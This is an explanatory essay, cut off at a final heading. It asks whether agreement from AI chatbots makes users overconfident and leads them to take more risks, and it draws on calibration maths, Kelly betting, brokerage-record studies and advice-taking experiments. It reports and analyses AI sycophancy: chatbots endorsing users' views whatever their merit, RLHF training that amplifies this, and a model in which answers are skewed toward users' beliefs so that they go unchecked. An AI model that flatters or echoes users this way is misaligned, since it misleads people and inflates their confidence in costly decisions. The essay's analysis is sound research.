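# Does agreement from AI advisors make people overconfident and readier to take risks?

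## How much confidence an advisor's agreement justifies

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, support or flatter users because of what they seem to want rather than on the merits. Chatbots do this often enough that computer scientists, psychologists and economists now study how it affects users. One worry is that someone who has half decided to buy a stock or leave a job will describe the idea to a chatbot, get its endorsement, and go ahead with more conviction, and perhaps more money, than is justified.

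The worry is that a chatbot's agreement makes a person more confident, that this confidence makes them act more boldly, and that acting boldly leads to a worse outcome. Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. People may discount praise that comes too easily. They may feel surer but stake the same amount, or stake more and do better because they had been too timid before. They may also grow more confident because the chatbot gave them good reasons, in which case they will be right more often as well. A rise in confidence is overconfidence only if accuracy does not rise by as much. Testing this therefore requires a way to compare confidence with accuracy, and a benchmark for how much confidence an advisor's agreement should produce.

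### Three errors under one name

Psychologists long used "overconfidence" for three different mistakes, which Moore and Healy separated in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). Overestimation is thinking one's own performance or ability is better than it is, as when a student believes she got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is overrating oneself relative to other people, as when a student guesses that her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief or estimate is correct. Researchers usually detect it by asking for ranges. If an analyst gives 90% ranges for the profits of twenty companies, about eighteen should contain the true figure, and if only nine do, the ranges are too narrow. In the studies Moore and Healy reviewed, people's 90% ranges contained the right answer less than half the time.

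These errors can move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks the pattern reverses. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they shift both estimates toward what they expected beforehand, especially their estimates of others. A chatbot that praises an investor's talent might therefore shift overplacement without changing the investor's price forecasts, and a study that measures only one of the three errors cannot show what happens to the other two.

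In one common study design, people choose between two answers and state how likely they are to have picked the right one. Overestimation and overprecision are the same in this design, because being too sure of the answer means overrating one's own performance on that question. The worked example below has this form, so the overconfidence in it is of both kinds.

### Calibration, the calibration gap and the Brier score

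Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If someone is well calibrated, 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are correct. The calibration gap is average stated confidence minus the percentage of answers that are correct, and a positive gap indicates overconfidence. For example, a forecaster who makes ten yes-or-no predictions at 80% confidence and gets six right has a gap of 20 percentage points.

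Because the gap is an average, opposite errors can cancel. Suppose someone reports 90% confidence on each of ten questions and 50% on each of ten more, and gets seven right in each batch. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the gap is zero, even though the person was overconfident in the first batch and underconfident in the second.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects such errors because it is calculated from each forecast separately. It is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and anyone can score 0.25 by always saying 50%. The forecaster with six hits out of ten at 80% confidence scores 0.04 for each hit and 0.64 for each miss, which averages 0.28, worse than if she had said 50% each time. Had she said 60% each time,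 she would have scored 0.24.

The Brier score also rewards a forecaster for being more confident in her right answers than in her wrong ones. If the same forecaster had given 90% to the six predictions that came true and 50% to the four that did not, her score would have been about 0.11, far better than 0.24, even though her average confidence of 74% would have been 14 points above her accuracy of 60%. A person can therefore become more useful as a forecaster and more overconfident at the same time, and a study of advice needs both measures to detect this.

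### Agreement, and why chatbots give it so freely

AI agreement is a response that endorses a view, plan or answer the user has already stated, whether or not it deserves endorsement. A user can't tell from a single endorsement that it is sycophantic. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, give the example of two users who ask about intermittent fasting. One writes that the science behind it is strong, the other that it is mostly a fad. The assistant tells the first that they are right and the second that they are right to be skeptical, and selects different findings for each. Either reply could pass for a fair reading of the evidence, so the sycophancy is apparent only when the two are compared.

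Definitions of sycophancy differ in what they require beyond agreement. *Pander Score* (2026) focuses on factual claims and counts support that follows the user's apparent stance further than any new evidence from the user justifies. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) excludes warmth, politeness and genuine agreement, but would count some replies without factual errors if they give up independent judgment to please the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define agreement mathematically as how strongly a response endorses the user's stance, whether or not the stance is true. They define sycophancy as the average of this agreement over prompts in which the stance is false.

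The usual explanation for chatbots' tendency to agree with users is their training. Developers commonly tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers adjust the chatbot to score well on that prediction. If those people favour replies that endorse what they already think, the second model learns to score agreement higher. Shapira and colleagues proved that light tuning increases agreement with false beliefs whenever endorsing a mistaken user earns a higher average score than correcting one. The effect nearly vanishes on questions where the untuned model gives the same answer whatever the user believes. Ratings from ordinary users can also encourage agreement. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a model update and attributed its sycophancy partly to putting too much weight on short-term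 feedback such as thumbs-up ratings.

Cheng and Reshidi offer a further explanation that doesn't depend on anyone rewarding agreement. In their economic model, users check an answer more often when it surprises them. A company that wants its chatbot to look reliable therefore gains by shifting some answers toward what the user already believes, because users check those answers less. When users check every answer at the same rate, the model predicts the opposite distortion, with answers bolder than the evidence warrants.

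### A worked example

Suppose a user faces a series of questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether a share price will rise or fall over the next month. Her initial leaning is right 60% of the time. She then consults an advisor who is right 80% of the time, doesn't know her leaning, and makes mistakes that are unrelated to hers.

A person leans toward the right answer on 60 of 100 two-option questions, and her advisor is right 80% of the time, whether or not she is. The advisor agrees with her on 48 of the 60 questions she gets right and 8 of the 40 she gets wrong. She is right in 48 of the 56 cases where they agree, so agreement justifies 86% confidence. She is right in only 12 of the 44 cases where they disagree, so disagreement should cut her confidence in her leaning to 27%, and she should switch to the other answer.

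Across all 100 questions, the correct confidence in her initial leaning still averages 60%, because it is 86% in the 56 cases where the advisor agrees and 27% in the 44 where it disagrees. With any advisor, a correct reasoner cannot expect beforehand that the conversation will make her more confident in her leaning, because the possible gains and losses in confidence, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out. If a group of well-calibrated people becomes more confident in their first answers on average after such consultations, they have given agreement too much weight or disagreement too little.

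Because she switches to the advisor's answer when they disagree, her final answers are right 80 times out of 100. Her average confidence in them is also 80%, which is 20 points higher than before, but she is no more overconfident. An experiment that finds people more confident in their decisions after talking to a chatbot therefore does not, by itself, show that they are overconfident.

Now suppose that the advisor simply echoes the user on some share *s* of questions and judges independently on the rest. Write *p* for the user's accuracy and *a* for the advisor's accuracy when it does judge. If the user is right, the advisor agrees with probability s + (1 − s)a. If the user is wrong, it agrees with probability s + (1 − s)(1 − a). By Bayes' rule, the chance that the user is right, given agreement, is

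p[s + (1 − s)a] / ( p[s + (1 − s)a] + (1 − p)[s + (1 − s)(1 − a)] )

If she is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), and the advisor echoes her three times in four (s = 0.75) and otherwise judges the question itself with 80% accuracy (a = 0.8), it agrees with 95% of her right answers and 80% of her wrong ones. In every 100 questions, it agrees with 57 right answers and 32 wrong ones, so an answer it agrees with has a 64% chance of being right. Its agreement justifies only 4 points of extra confidence, compared with 26 if it never echoed her. When the advisor disagrees, her answer still has a 27% chance of being right, because the advisor disagrees only when it has judged the question itself, but this now happens 11 times in 100 instead of 44. Her justified confidence, averaged over all the questions, is again 60%.

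How much an advisor's agreement should raise a user's confidence depends on its diagnostic value, which is how much likelier the advisor is to agree when the user is right than when the user is wrong. The independent advisor agrees 80% of the time when the user is right and 20% when the user is wrong, a ratio of 4. For the echoing advisor, the rates are 95% and 80%, a ratio of about 1.2. Multiplying the user's starting odds of 3 to 2 by these ratios gives new odds of 6 to 1 with the independent advisor and about 1.8 to 1 with the echoing one. A test that measures only how often a chatbot endorses false beliefs gives just one of the two rates needed to calculate the ratio. Greater expertise does little to increase the echoing advisor's ratio. Even if that advisor were infallible whenever it judged for itself, its agreement would justify only 67% confidence.

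It is hard to say whether 0.75 is realistic. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a similar chatbot, which validates the user with a fixed probability and is otherwise impartial, and cites 50% to 70% as a rough real-world range. In the example above, a rate of 50% would justify 69% confidence, and a rate of 70% would justify 65%. The range comes from a study called SycEval, which found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of its test conversations, according to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025). SycEval tested models that developers have long since replaced, and its prompts challenged their answers, either beforehand or afterwards, whereas the user in the example only states a leaning. The 58% also includes cases in which the user was right and the chatbot was right to give way. The true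 rate probably varies by subject too. Cheng and Reshidi cite tests in which models adopted a self-described expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics.

Philosophers have made a similar point about human experts. Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asked how much a layperson should trust an expert because others agree with that expert. He described a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, just as hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds none if all four merely repeat it. Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), replied that the principle behind these examples does not hold in general, and that agreement can carry some weight without independence. The formula allows for both. An advisor that always echoes the user (s = 1) has a ratio of exactly 1 and leaves the user at 60%, while one that echoes most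 of the time still provides a little evidence.

### When the user takes an echo for a second opinion

Suppose the user does not know about the echoing and treats every agreement as independent, so she is 86% confident whenever the advisor agrees. The table compares her with users who weigh the advice correctly. All of them switch answers when the advisor disagrees.

| Situation | Final answers right, out of 100 | Average confidence | Calibration gap | Brier score |
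|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 60 | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Independent advisor, weighed correctly | 80 | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Echoing advisor, weighed correctly | 65 | 65% | 0 | 0.23 |
| Echoing advisor, taken for independent | 65 | 84% | 19 points | 0.27 |

The last row shows the pattern to look for in the evidence, which a researcher who counted only correct answers would miss, concluding that the advice worked. With the echoing advisor, this user gets 65 answers right instead of 60, because its rare disagreements are worth following. But her confidence also rises by 24 points, and her Brier score is worse than it would have been without the advice.

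*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that even a perfectly rational user, with no vanity or wishful thinking, becomes overconfident if she mistakes examples chosen to fit her view for independent evidence. Further rounds of agreement can compound the error. In the model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), a user who knows roughly how often the advisor echoes her can discount its agreement accordingly.

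There is some evidence that people read too much into agreement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gave participants AI advice that combined several kinds of data, and showed them what each kind indicated separately. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether those indications matched or conflicted, so a match carried no information about whether the advice was correct. Participants still followed the advice more when the indications matched. This only indirectly supports the idea that a chatbot's endorsement would have the same effect, because the agreement was among the AI's own sources rather than with the participant's opinion.

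### From belief to stake

Excess confidence costs nothing until someone acts on it. Bets at even money, which pay as much as the bettor staked, give the simplest way to put a price on it. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire and can bet on them again and again. Betting everything each time maximises the gambler's expected wealth, but one wrong tip wipes it out, and sooner or later a wrong tip arrives. Kelly instead looked for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If the gambler wins with probability *q* and always stakes a fraction *f* of current wealth, each win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The long-run growth rate per bet is then

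q log(1 + f) + (1 − q) log(1 − f)

and this is highest when f = 2q − 1. A bettor with a 60% chance of winning should stake 20%, and one with a 50% chance should stake nothing.

When the echoing advisor agrees, the user believes she has an 86% chance of winning and stakes 71% of her wealth. Her true chance is 64%, for which the right stake is 28%. Over 25 such bets, a 64% chance would typically produce 16 wins and 9 losses. With those results, a bettor who starts with $1,000 and stakes 71% of her wealth each time ends with about $70, while one who stakes 28% ends with about $2,700. In the long run, the first loses roughly 10% of her wealth per bet and the second gains about 4%.

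The mistake is hard to notice because every one of the large bets is favourable, with an expected profit of about 20% of her wealth. She is right to bet on her answer but stakes too much. Across many such bettors, average wealth would even rise because a few would have long winning runs, while the typical bettor's wealth would sink toward zero. The harm also depends on the size of the error. At a true chance of 64%, her wealth shrinks in the long run only if she stakes more than about 53% of it, as she would if she believed her chance was above about 77%. Milder overconfidence slows growth without reversing it. If she ignored the echoing advisor's agreement altogether and staked 20%, her wealth would grow only slightly more slowly than at the best stake, by 3.7% per bet instead of 4.1%.

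All this depends on the bettor staking more as his confidence grows and reinvesting his winnings. Kelly's counterexample is a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week and doesn't let him reinvest. His best strategy is to always bet the whole dollar on the more promising side, so he makes the same bet whether he is 64% or 86% confident. Many real choices, such as whether to accept a job offer, are closer to his situation, and in those overconfidence matters only if it changes the decision.

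People don't size bets this way by instinct either. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people, mostly economics and finance students and young finance professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin that they were told would land heads 60% of the time. A player who staked between 10% and 20% of their money on heads each time would have had a 95% chance of reaching the $250 maximum. Only 21% of players reached it, and 28% went bust. Eighteen players bet all their money on a single flip, and 41 bet on tails at some point. The average stake was 15%, below what Kelly's rule prescribes, but players swung between betting too little and too much.

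Three-quarters of the players who later answered a question about the coin's bias believed the stated odds. People can therefore make ruinous bets by staking too much on odds they judge correctly, as well as by overestimating their odds. If people take bigger risks after talking to a chatbot, a researcher cannot infer from that alone that the chatbot made them overconfident.

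## Overconfidence and trading in brokerage records

Long before people consulted chatbots, economists were trying to separate overconfidence from other causes of risk-taking. They found much of their evidence in the stock market, because brokerages record every trade and researchers can use later prices to judge how each one turned out. *Overconfident Investors, Predictable Returns, and Excessive Trading* (Daniel and Hirshleifer, 2016) explains how much investors should trade according to financial theory. When someone buys shares hoping to beat the market, the seller's willingness to sell suggests that she may know something the buyer doesn't. If investors took such signs seriously, they would trade to raise cash or spread their risks but would rarely bet against each other. Yet in 2014 they traded $29.5 trillion of shares in the 500 largest US companies, nearly double the country's annual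 output.

### Why overconfident investors should trade more

Odean (1998), in *Volume, Volatility, Price and Profit When All Traders Are Above Average*, offered an explanation based on overprecision, in which traders overestimate how precise their information is. In his market models, expected trading volume rose whichever group was overconfident, and the overconfident traders were worse off, counting both risk and profit.

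A simplified example shows the steps. Suppose a share trades at $50, and prices like this one typically miss the true value by about $10 (one standard deviation). An investor's research, which the price does not yet reflect, puts the value at $60, but research of this kind typically misses by $20. Her best estimate lies between the two figures. It moves from the price toward her research by the fraction

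10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.2

which gives $52. If she wrongly believes that her research misses by only $10, the fraction is 0.5 and her estimate is $55. A second investor whose research points to $40 should arrive at $48, but with the same overconfidence arrives at $45. The gap between their estimates grows from $4 to $10, and they have more reason to trade with each other.

Suppose that buying the share and later selling it costs $3. An investor who weighs her research correctly expects to gain $2 before costs, so she doesn't buy. The overconfident investor expects to gain $5, so she buys and loses $1 on average. She also buys too many shares. In the usual textbook model, investors size a position by dividing the expected gain by the variance they believe remains. Ignoring costs, the overconfident investor would want four times as many shares as she should, because she expects a larger gain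 and sees less risk.

Odean points out in *Do Investors Trade Too Much?* (1999) that an investor who only overrates her information loses, on average, no more than her trading costs. Even if the information is worthless, the shares she buys do about as well as the shares she sells. She does worse than that on average only if she also misreads the information.

Gervais and Odean (2001), in *Learning to be Overconfident*, modelled how traders might come to overrate themselves. In their model, a new trader doesn't know his ability and judges it by his successes and failures, but he takes too much credit for the successes. His overconfidence tends to grow early in his career and then shrink as he gains experience.

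### What investors' accounts show

Odean's 1999 study used the trades in 10,000 accounts at a discount brokerage from 1987 to 1993. He chose a discount brokerage because brokers who advise customers can encourage needless trades to earn commissions. The records therefore show what people did without a broker's advice, which makes them good evidence about overconfidence, but they can't show how an advisor changes it.

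Selling one share and buying another cost these customers about 5.9% on average. Over the following year, the shares they bought returned 3.3 percentage points less than the shares they sold, before trading costs. The shares they bought still did worse when Odean excluded trades that seemed to have another purpose, such as raising cash, saving tax or reducing risk. These investors were therefore misreading their information, and overprecision alone can't explain their losses.

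Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, followed 66,465 households at a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The average household turned over 75% of its portfolio each year and earned 16.4% annually, while the market returned 17.9%. The households that traded most earned 11.4%. At those rates, $10,000 would have grown over six years to about $27,000 in the market and about $19,000 for the heaviest traders.

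Trading costs explain most of the difference in net returns between heavy and light traders. When Barber and Odean sorted the households into five groups by how much they traded, returns before costs varied little between the groups. But a typical purchase and later sale cost about 4%, including commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices. Some trading apps now charge no commission, so an AI advisor that only encouraged people to trade more often would lose them less money than these households lost by overtrading, unless it also led them to choose worse shares or take bigger positions.

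The 2000 study did not measure confidence. Barber and Odean's next study, *Boys will be Boys* (2001), used gender as a stand-in for it, because psychologists had found that men are more overconfident than women in areas such as finance. In the records of more than 35,000 households, men traded 45% more than women. According to Daniel and Hirshleifer, trading lowered men's annual returns by 0.94 percentage points more than women's, while returns before costs did not differ significantly. In a subsample, 62.5% of men and 47.8% of women called their experience good or extensive, according to UC Davis' *Overconfidence Defrauds Investors, Study Finds*. But the men may really have had more experience, and men and women may differ in other ways that affect trading, such as how much they enjoy it.

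Daniel and Hirshleifer report that the early online traders in Barber and Odean's 2002 study tended to move online after unusually good results, and that they then traded more aggressively and harmed themselves by it. Gervais and Odean's model would predict this if the good results had made them overconfident. However, online trading is also easier, which could increase trading by itself. And people who change their habits after a lucky run usually do worse afterwards, whether or not they have become overconfident.

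### Other reasons for heavy trading

Some people may trade because they enjoy it. *Asset Pricing When Trading is Entertainment* (2021) models a market that includes such investors, who could lose money year after year without any mistaken beliefs about their abilities. *Tech-Enabled Financial Data Access, Retail Investors, and Gambling-Like Behavior* (Havakhor, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that individual investors trade less when lottery jackpots are larger. A larger jackpot gives investors no reason to doubt their stock-picking, so at least some of their trading seems to be a substitute for gambling.

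Investors can also have sound reasons to trade, such as paying for college or rebalancing their savings after a change in income. Bonaparte and Cooper (2010), in *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns*, examined whether overconfidence is needed to explain the pattern in the brokerage accounts Barber and Odean studied. Daniel and Hirshleifer think financial needs like these are too limited to explain how much people trade or the costs they accept. Those needs also wouldn't explain why the shares investors bought in Odean's 1999 data went on to do worse than the shares they sold.

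Kelley and Tetlock (2013) fitted a model to US trading data and concluded that volume would be 100 times smaller without trading based on overconfidence. But as Daniel and Hirshleifer describe the model, uninformed investors trade only to hedge or because they are overconfident, so anyone who traded for fun would presumably be counted as overconfident.

A chatbot could also affect trading through these other motives. For instance, if it makes picking stocks more entertaining, people might trade more without becoming more confident.

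### Measuring confidence directly

Glaser and Weber, in *Overconfidence and Trading Volume* (2007), asked about 3,000 customers of an online broker to answer a questionnaire, and compared the answers of 215 who responded with their trades. Investors who wrongly thought that their skill or past performance was above average (overplacement) traded more. Miscalibration, which here means overprecision, had no relation to trading volume. That is a problem for most models of overconfident investors, including Odean's, because they assume overprecision. With only 215 investors, the study could have missed a modest effect of overprecision, although it did detect the effect of overplacement. The investors who responded also may not be typical.

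A larger survey found a similar pattern. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026), in *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, asked clients of a Dutch financial institution in July 2020 how their 2019 returns ranked among those of its other individual investors, and linked the answers to account records. Among 1,479 clients, those who ranked themselves higher had made more trades since 2013, even when the researchers controlled for their actual rank. Because the trades came before the survey, active trading may have raised these clients' opinion of themselves rather than resulted from it. The clients were also barely overconfident on average, placing themselves at the 56th percentile when they were actually at the 55th.

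Grinblatt and Keloharju (2009) avoided much of this timing problem by using a psychological test that all Finnish men take at age 19 or 20, when success in the market is unlikely to have inflated their scores. Daniel and Hirshleifer report that men who scored as overconfident later traded more often, and so did men prone to sensation seeking, the desire for new and exciting experiences. Both explanations of heavy trading therefore have some support, and a study that measured only confidence might wrongly attribute some thrill-seeking trades to overconfidence.

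Overprecision plays a larger role in studies of laboratory markets. Daniel and Hirshleifer report that in one such study, by Biais and colleagues (2005), participants who overrated the precision of their information traded less successfully. They were also more prone to the winner's curse, in which the person who most overestimates an asset's value ends up buying it. Gödker and colleagues list another laboratory study, by Deaves, Lüders and Luo (2009), among those in which overconfident investors trade more than is good for them.

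### Experiments that raise investors' confidence

Gödker and colleagues suspected that investors judge their skill by counting the shares they have sold at a gain and at a loss, ignoring gains and losses on shares they still hold. Most investors are quicker to sell winners than losers (the disposition effect), so counting this way would make them overrate their skill.

To test the idea, the researchers asked 301 Americans to pick stocks in an online game. Some stocks had a 60% chance of rising each period and the rest had a 40% chance, but players saw only three past price changes for each. After each of the first four periods, the computer sold one of the player's stocks. Whenever possible, it sold a stock that had gained for one group and one that had lost for the other. Players also saw the results of the stocks they still held, and their pay depended on both the sold and the remaining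 stocks.

The two groups chose equally well, picking 5.8 good stocks out of 18 on average. But when asked how likely they were to finish in the top half of ten players if they played again, those whose winners had been sold said 59% and those whose losers had been sold said 47%. Both groups also overestimated how many good stocks they had picked, guessing 7.8 in the first group and 6.9 in the second. The sales changed both overplacement and overestimation, even though they gave participants no information about their skill.

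A second experiment, with 602 people, tested whether this confidence affected risk-taking. After a similar game, participants chose how many risky stocks to buy, from none to six, and put the rest of their money in a safe bond. Buying three gave the best expected payoff. Participants whose winning stocks the computer had sold bought 3.6 on average, and 55% of them bought more than three. The other group bought 3.1 on average, and 42% bought more than three. Adjusting for participants' earlier investments, results in the game and gender reduced the gap between these percentages from 13 points to 9.

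This is among the clearest evidence that inflated confidence can lead to excessive risk, but the researchers randomly assigned the kind of sale, not the confidence itself, and people may gamble more after seeing gains for other reasons. For example, they may treat winnings as money they can afford to lose. The excess risk also cost very little, since buying all six stocks instead of three reduced the portfolio's expected value from about $211 to $208 in game money, or about three cents in actual pay.

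In a third experiment, the researchers told 305 players how the computer chose which stocks to sell. Those whose winning stocks it had sold were still 18 percentage points more confident than the others. Users might find an AI advisor's agreement similarly hard to discount, even when they know how often it agrees with them. Across all three experiments, the players whose losing stocks the computer had sold were underconfident, putting their chance of finishing in the top half at 45%.

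Accurate feedback can have a similar effect when it is favourable. *The Confidence Trap in DIY Investing*, from Smith School of Business, describes an experiment by Cory Hinds in which 194 people traded with $10,000 of pretend money for four weeks. After the first week, half of them saw the market's results alongside their own. Those who learned they had beaten the market moved money out of an index fund, which tracks the market. Those who learned they had fallen short did not significantly change their holdings. Gervais and Odean's traders learn in the same lopsided way, giving their successes too much weight.

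### When Yahoo cut off the data

Havakhor and colleagues studied a free Yahoo Finance data interface that let users' software download price histories for many stocks at once. Like a chatbot, it gave ordinary investors something once reserved for professionals. Yahoo shut it down without warning on May 16, 2017. The researchers compared trading in the month before the shutdown with the month after, using stocks that individual investors favour as the affected group and other stocks as the comparison.

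Individuals' trading in the favoured stocks fell 8.6% to 10.5%, depending on how the researchers identified those stocks, while their trading in the others barely changed. Large institutions did not cut back, and there was no similar drop at the same time a year earlier. But when the researchers widened the window to four months, the effect became small and statistically insignificant. They think investors had found other sources of data.

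The remaining purchases, but not the sales, also predicted returns better, which would make sense if the interface had been encouraging poor trades. This improvement is less certain than the fall in volume. In the main comparison, about half of it arises because individuals' purchases of the other stocks became worse predictors, which the shutdown does not obviously explain. With two other ways of identifying the favoured stocks, this share was a little under a third.

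Since market data can't show what investors believed, the researchers also ran an experiment with 282 people who had trading experience, recruited mainly through investing forums on Reddit. Each had $3,000 to invest in 100 real stocks with disguised names. One group could only look up stocks one at a time. A second could also see the past year's five best performers, and a third had the search tool, that list and a spreadsheet of price histories for every stock. Compared with the first group, people with the spreadsheet invested about 6 percentage points more of their budget and earned 3.7 percentage points less over four weeks. Adding the list alone made no significant difference.

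People with the spreadsheet also became more confident on all three measures. They ranked themselves higher against other participants (overplacement), gave narrower ranges for future stock prices and returns (overprecision), and were less willing to hand their money to an index fund or automated advisor. Their returns were lower, so the extra confidence was unjustified. The researchers called the third measure an illusion of control, but it could equally reflect a preference for picking stocks. Because all three measures rose together, the experiment can't show whether overplacement or overprecision led people to invest more.

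### The kind of overconfidence that AI agreement would have to raise

In theory, overprecision plays the main role in trading, but in Glaser and Weber's data only overplacement predicted trading. One possible explanation is that an investor trades when she disagrees with the price and thinks she knows better than the person on the other side. An investor who is far too sure that a $50 share is worth $50 therefore has no reason to buy or sell it. The overconfident investor in the worked example disagreed with the price and thought she knew better because she gave her own research too much weight and the market's judgment too little. A test that only checks whether her ranges are too narrow wouldn't measure how she compares herself with other people.

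A chatbot's agreement could therefore affect trading in two ways. If it tells an investor that her $60 valuation is sound, she may become surer of that figure and buy more of that share, without trading more often in general. The evidence suggests that she would trade more often only if she came to rate herself more highly relative to other investors. Praise for her insight might have that effect, and so might a long run of endorsements, if she keeps count of them as the players in Gödker and colleagues' game seem to have kept count of their gains.

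The effect would also depend on what the investor proposes. A chatbot that supports her plan to put her savings in an index fund and ignore the news could make her more confident and lead her to trade less.

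## Agreement from other people, in the laboratory and on investors' message boards

Brokerage records don't show who encouraged investors to trade. Psychologists have studied encouragement in the laboratory, where they can control what participants hear from other people and check the answers afterwards. Other researchers have studied online message boards, where investors choose whose opinions to read. Human agreement is the natural comparison for a chatbot's because a chatbot's agreement may affect people's confidence no more than a friend's does.

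### The standard advice experiment

In the usual design, a participant estimates something, such as the calories in a boiled egg, and rates her confidence. She then sees another person's estimate, gives a final estimate and rates her confidence again. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system, and researchers have since used similar designs with AI advisors. The most common measure is the weight a participant gives to the advice:

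(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If she first says 100 calories, sees advice of 140 and settles on 110, the weight is 0.25. This weight is a poor measure of agreement's effect. If the advice is 102 and she stays at 100, the weight is zero, even if she is now much surer of her answer. To measure that effect, a researcher has to compare the two confidence ratings.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, did this in six experiments with 344 people in total. In the first, 27 students estimated the distances between 60 pairs of European capitals. A computer produced the advice by raising or lowering each student's estimate by 5% to 75%, but the students believed it came from someone who had ranked 7th out of 100 in an earlier study.

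Students' confidence rose most when the advice was closest to their first estimate, even though they kept that estimate about 80% of the time. According to the fitted curve, confidence rose by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale when the advice was 5% away. The gain was no longer distinguishable from zero once the advice was 35% to 40% away, but even large disagreements did not make students less confident on average.

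The computer's advice contained no information about the true distances, so students had no real grounds for the extra confidence. But the researchers had misled them about where the advice came from, and close agreement with a skilled stranger would have been a good reason to feel surer. The experiment shows how strongly people respond to apparent agreement, but not that they respond irrationally.

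The advisor's supposed skill also mattered. In two later experiments, confidence rose more among participants who believed their advisor had ranked 7th than among those who believed theirs had ranked 78th. A chatbot's agreement might likewise have more effect on users who think of it as an expert.

### Opinions selected because they agree

In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) tested whether people notice when agreement is worthless. Participants estimated the calories in foods and then saw three other people's estimates. The researchers either drew these at random from earlier participants' answers or picked ones close to the participant's own. People gave more accurate final answers after seeing the random estimates but were more confident after seeing the ones close to their own.

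An invented example shows why. Suppose a food has 200 calories and a participant guesses 300. Earlier participants guessed 120, 160, 190, 220, 260, 290 and 310. Three guesses drawn at random might be 160, 190 and 290, and averaging these with her own guess gives 235. The three closest to hers are 260, 290 and 310, and averaging those with her own gives 290. The closest three look like strong support, but she would have found support whatever she guessed. If she had guessed 150, the closest three would have been 120, 160 and 190.

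In an earlier summary of the work, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2008) report that the participants knew on each trial how the opinions had been sampled.

Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* describes experiments at the University of New South Wales that began by replicating a Yale study. In that study, people were as convinced by several sources repeating one original as by several independent sources. People became better at recognising a real consensus when the researchers explained where the information came from and how the original sources had reached their conclusions. Explaining how a chatbot arrived at a particular answer might therefore help more than only warning people that it tends to agree.

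### When agreement deserves confidence

According to Schultze and colleagues, advice close to a person's own estimate justifies more confidence when the two people made their estimates independently and neither has a large bias.

Suppose a share is equally likely to rise or fall, and four investors are each right about such questions 60% of the time. If their errors are unrelated and all four agree, there is an 84% chance that they are right. If three of them repeat the same newsletter, which is also right 60% of the time, only one independent opinion supports the fourth investor's view instead of three, and the chance is 69%. If she took her view from that newsletter too, the chance is 60%, the same as if she had asked nobody. Evidence is lost in the same way with the echoing advisor, although these investors are not trying to please anyone.

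A shared bias has a similar effect. Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011) asked long-term dance partners to estimate their performance scores. Both partners tended to guess too high, and combining their estimates did not improve accuracy. In another of the researchers' studies, however, combining estimates did make pairs more accurate.

On some questions, agreement should lower confidence. If a question is so misleading that each of the four investors has only a 40% chance of being right, an answer that all four choose independently has a 16% chance of being correct. People rarely know when they face such a question. In a study by the psychologist Asher Koriat, whose abstract appears on MindBlog (2012), people's confidence tracked how widely others shared their answer, not whether it was correct. Koriat also paired participants in the analysis, without having them confer, and took the more confident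 member's answer. This generally improved decisions, but when most participants were wrong, it produced worse decisions than the better member of the pair made alone.

### Confidence from explaining oneself

Talking with others can also make people more confident, even when no one agrees with them. *Interaction with others increases decision confidence* (Heath and Gonzalez, 1995) reports three studies of people who talked with others and then made a final decision alone. Some predicted sports results, which the researchers could check. Discussion made these people more confident but no more accurate. It also did not improve their calibration or their ability to tell their right predictions from their wrong ones.

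Other participants discussed dilemmas about how much risk to take. Even when everyone they talked to disagreed with them, they often kept their choice and lost no confidence in it. Heath and Gonzalez suggest that people become more confident because they have to justify their choices. In their third study, people who built a case for their position without talking to anyone also became more confident, though the researchers call this a preliminary test.

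Someone who types out a plan for a chatbot may therefore feel surer of it before the reply appears. If she feels surer afterwards, part of the change may come from her own explanation, and that part might have occurred even if the chatbot had disagreed.

Discussion sometimes improves accuracy. Minson and colleagues found that pairs made more accurate numerical estimates when they had to agree on a figure through discussion than when they only exchanged numbers. This result may differ from Heath and Gonzalez's because two people can compromise on a number, which partly cancels their errors, but cannot compromise on which team will win. Accuracy improved more when people asked what their partner's estimate was based on than when they explained their own.

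People who become more confident by working with others can also become less open to correction. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes an experiment in which pairs could revise their joint estimates after seeing outside opinions. The pairs would have been significantly more accurate if they had yielded to those opinions. If a chatbot's endorsement has this effect, some of the harm will come later, when the user dismisses someone else's warning.

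### Investors who choose agreeing company

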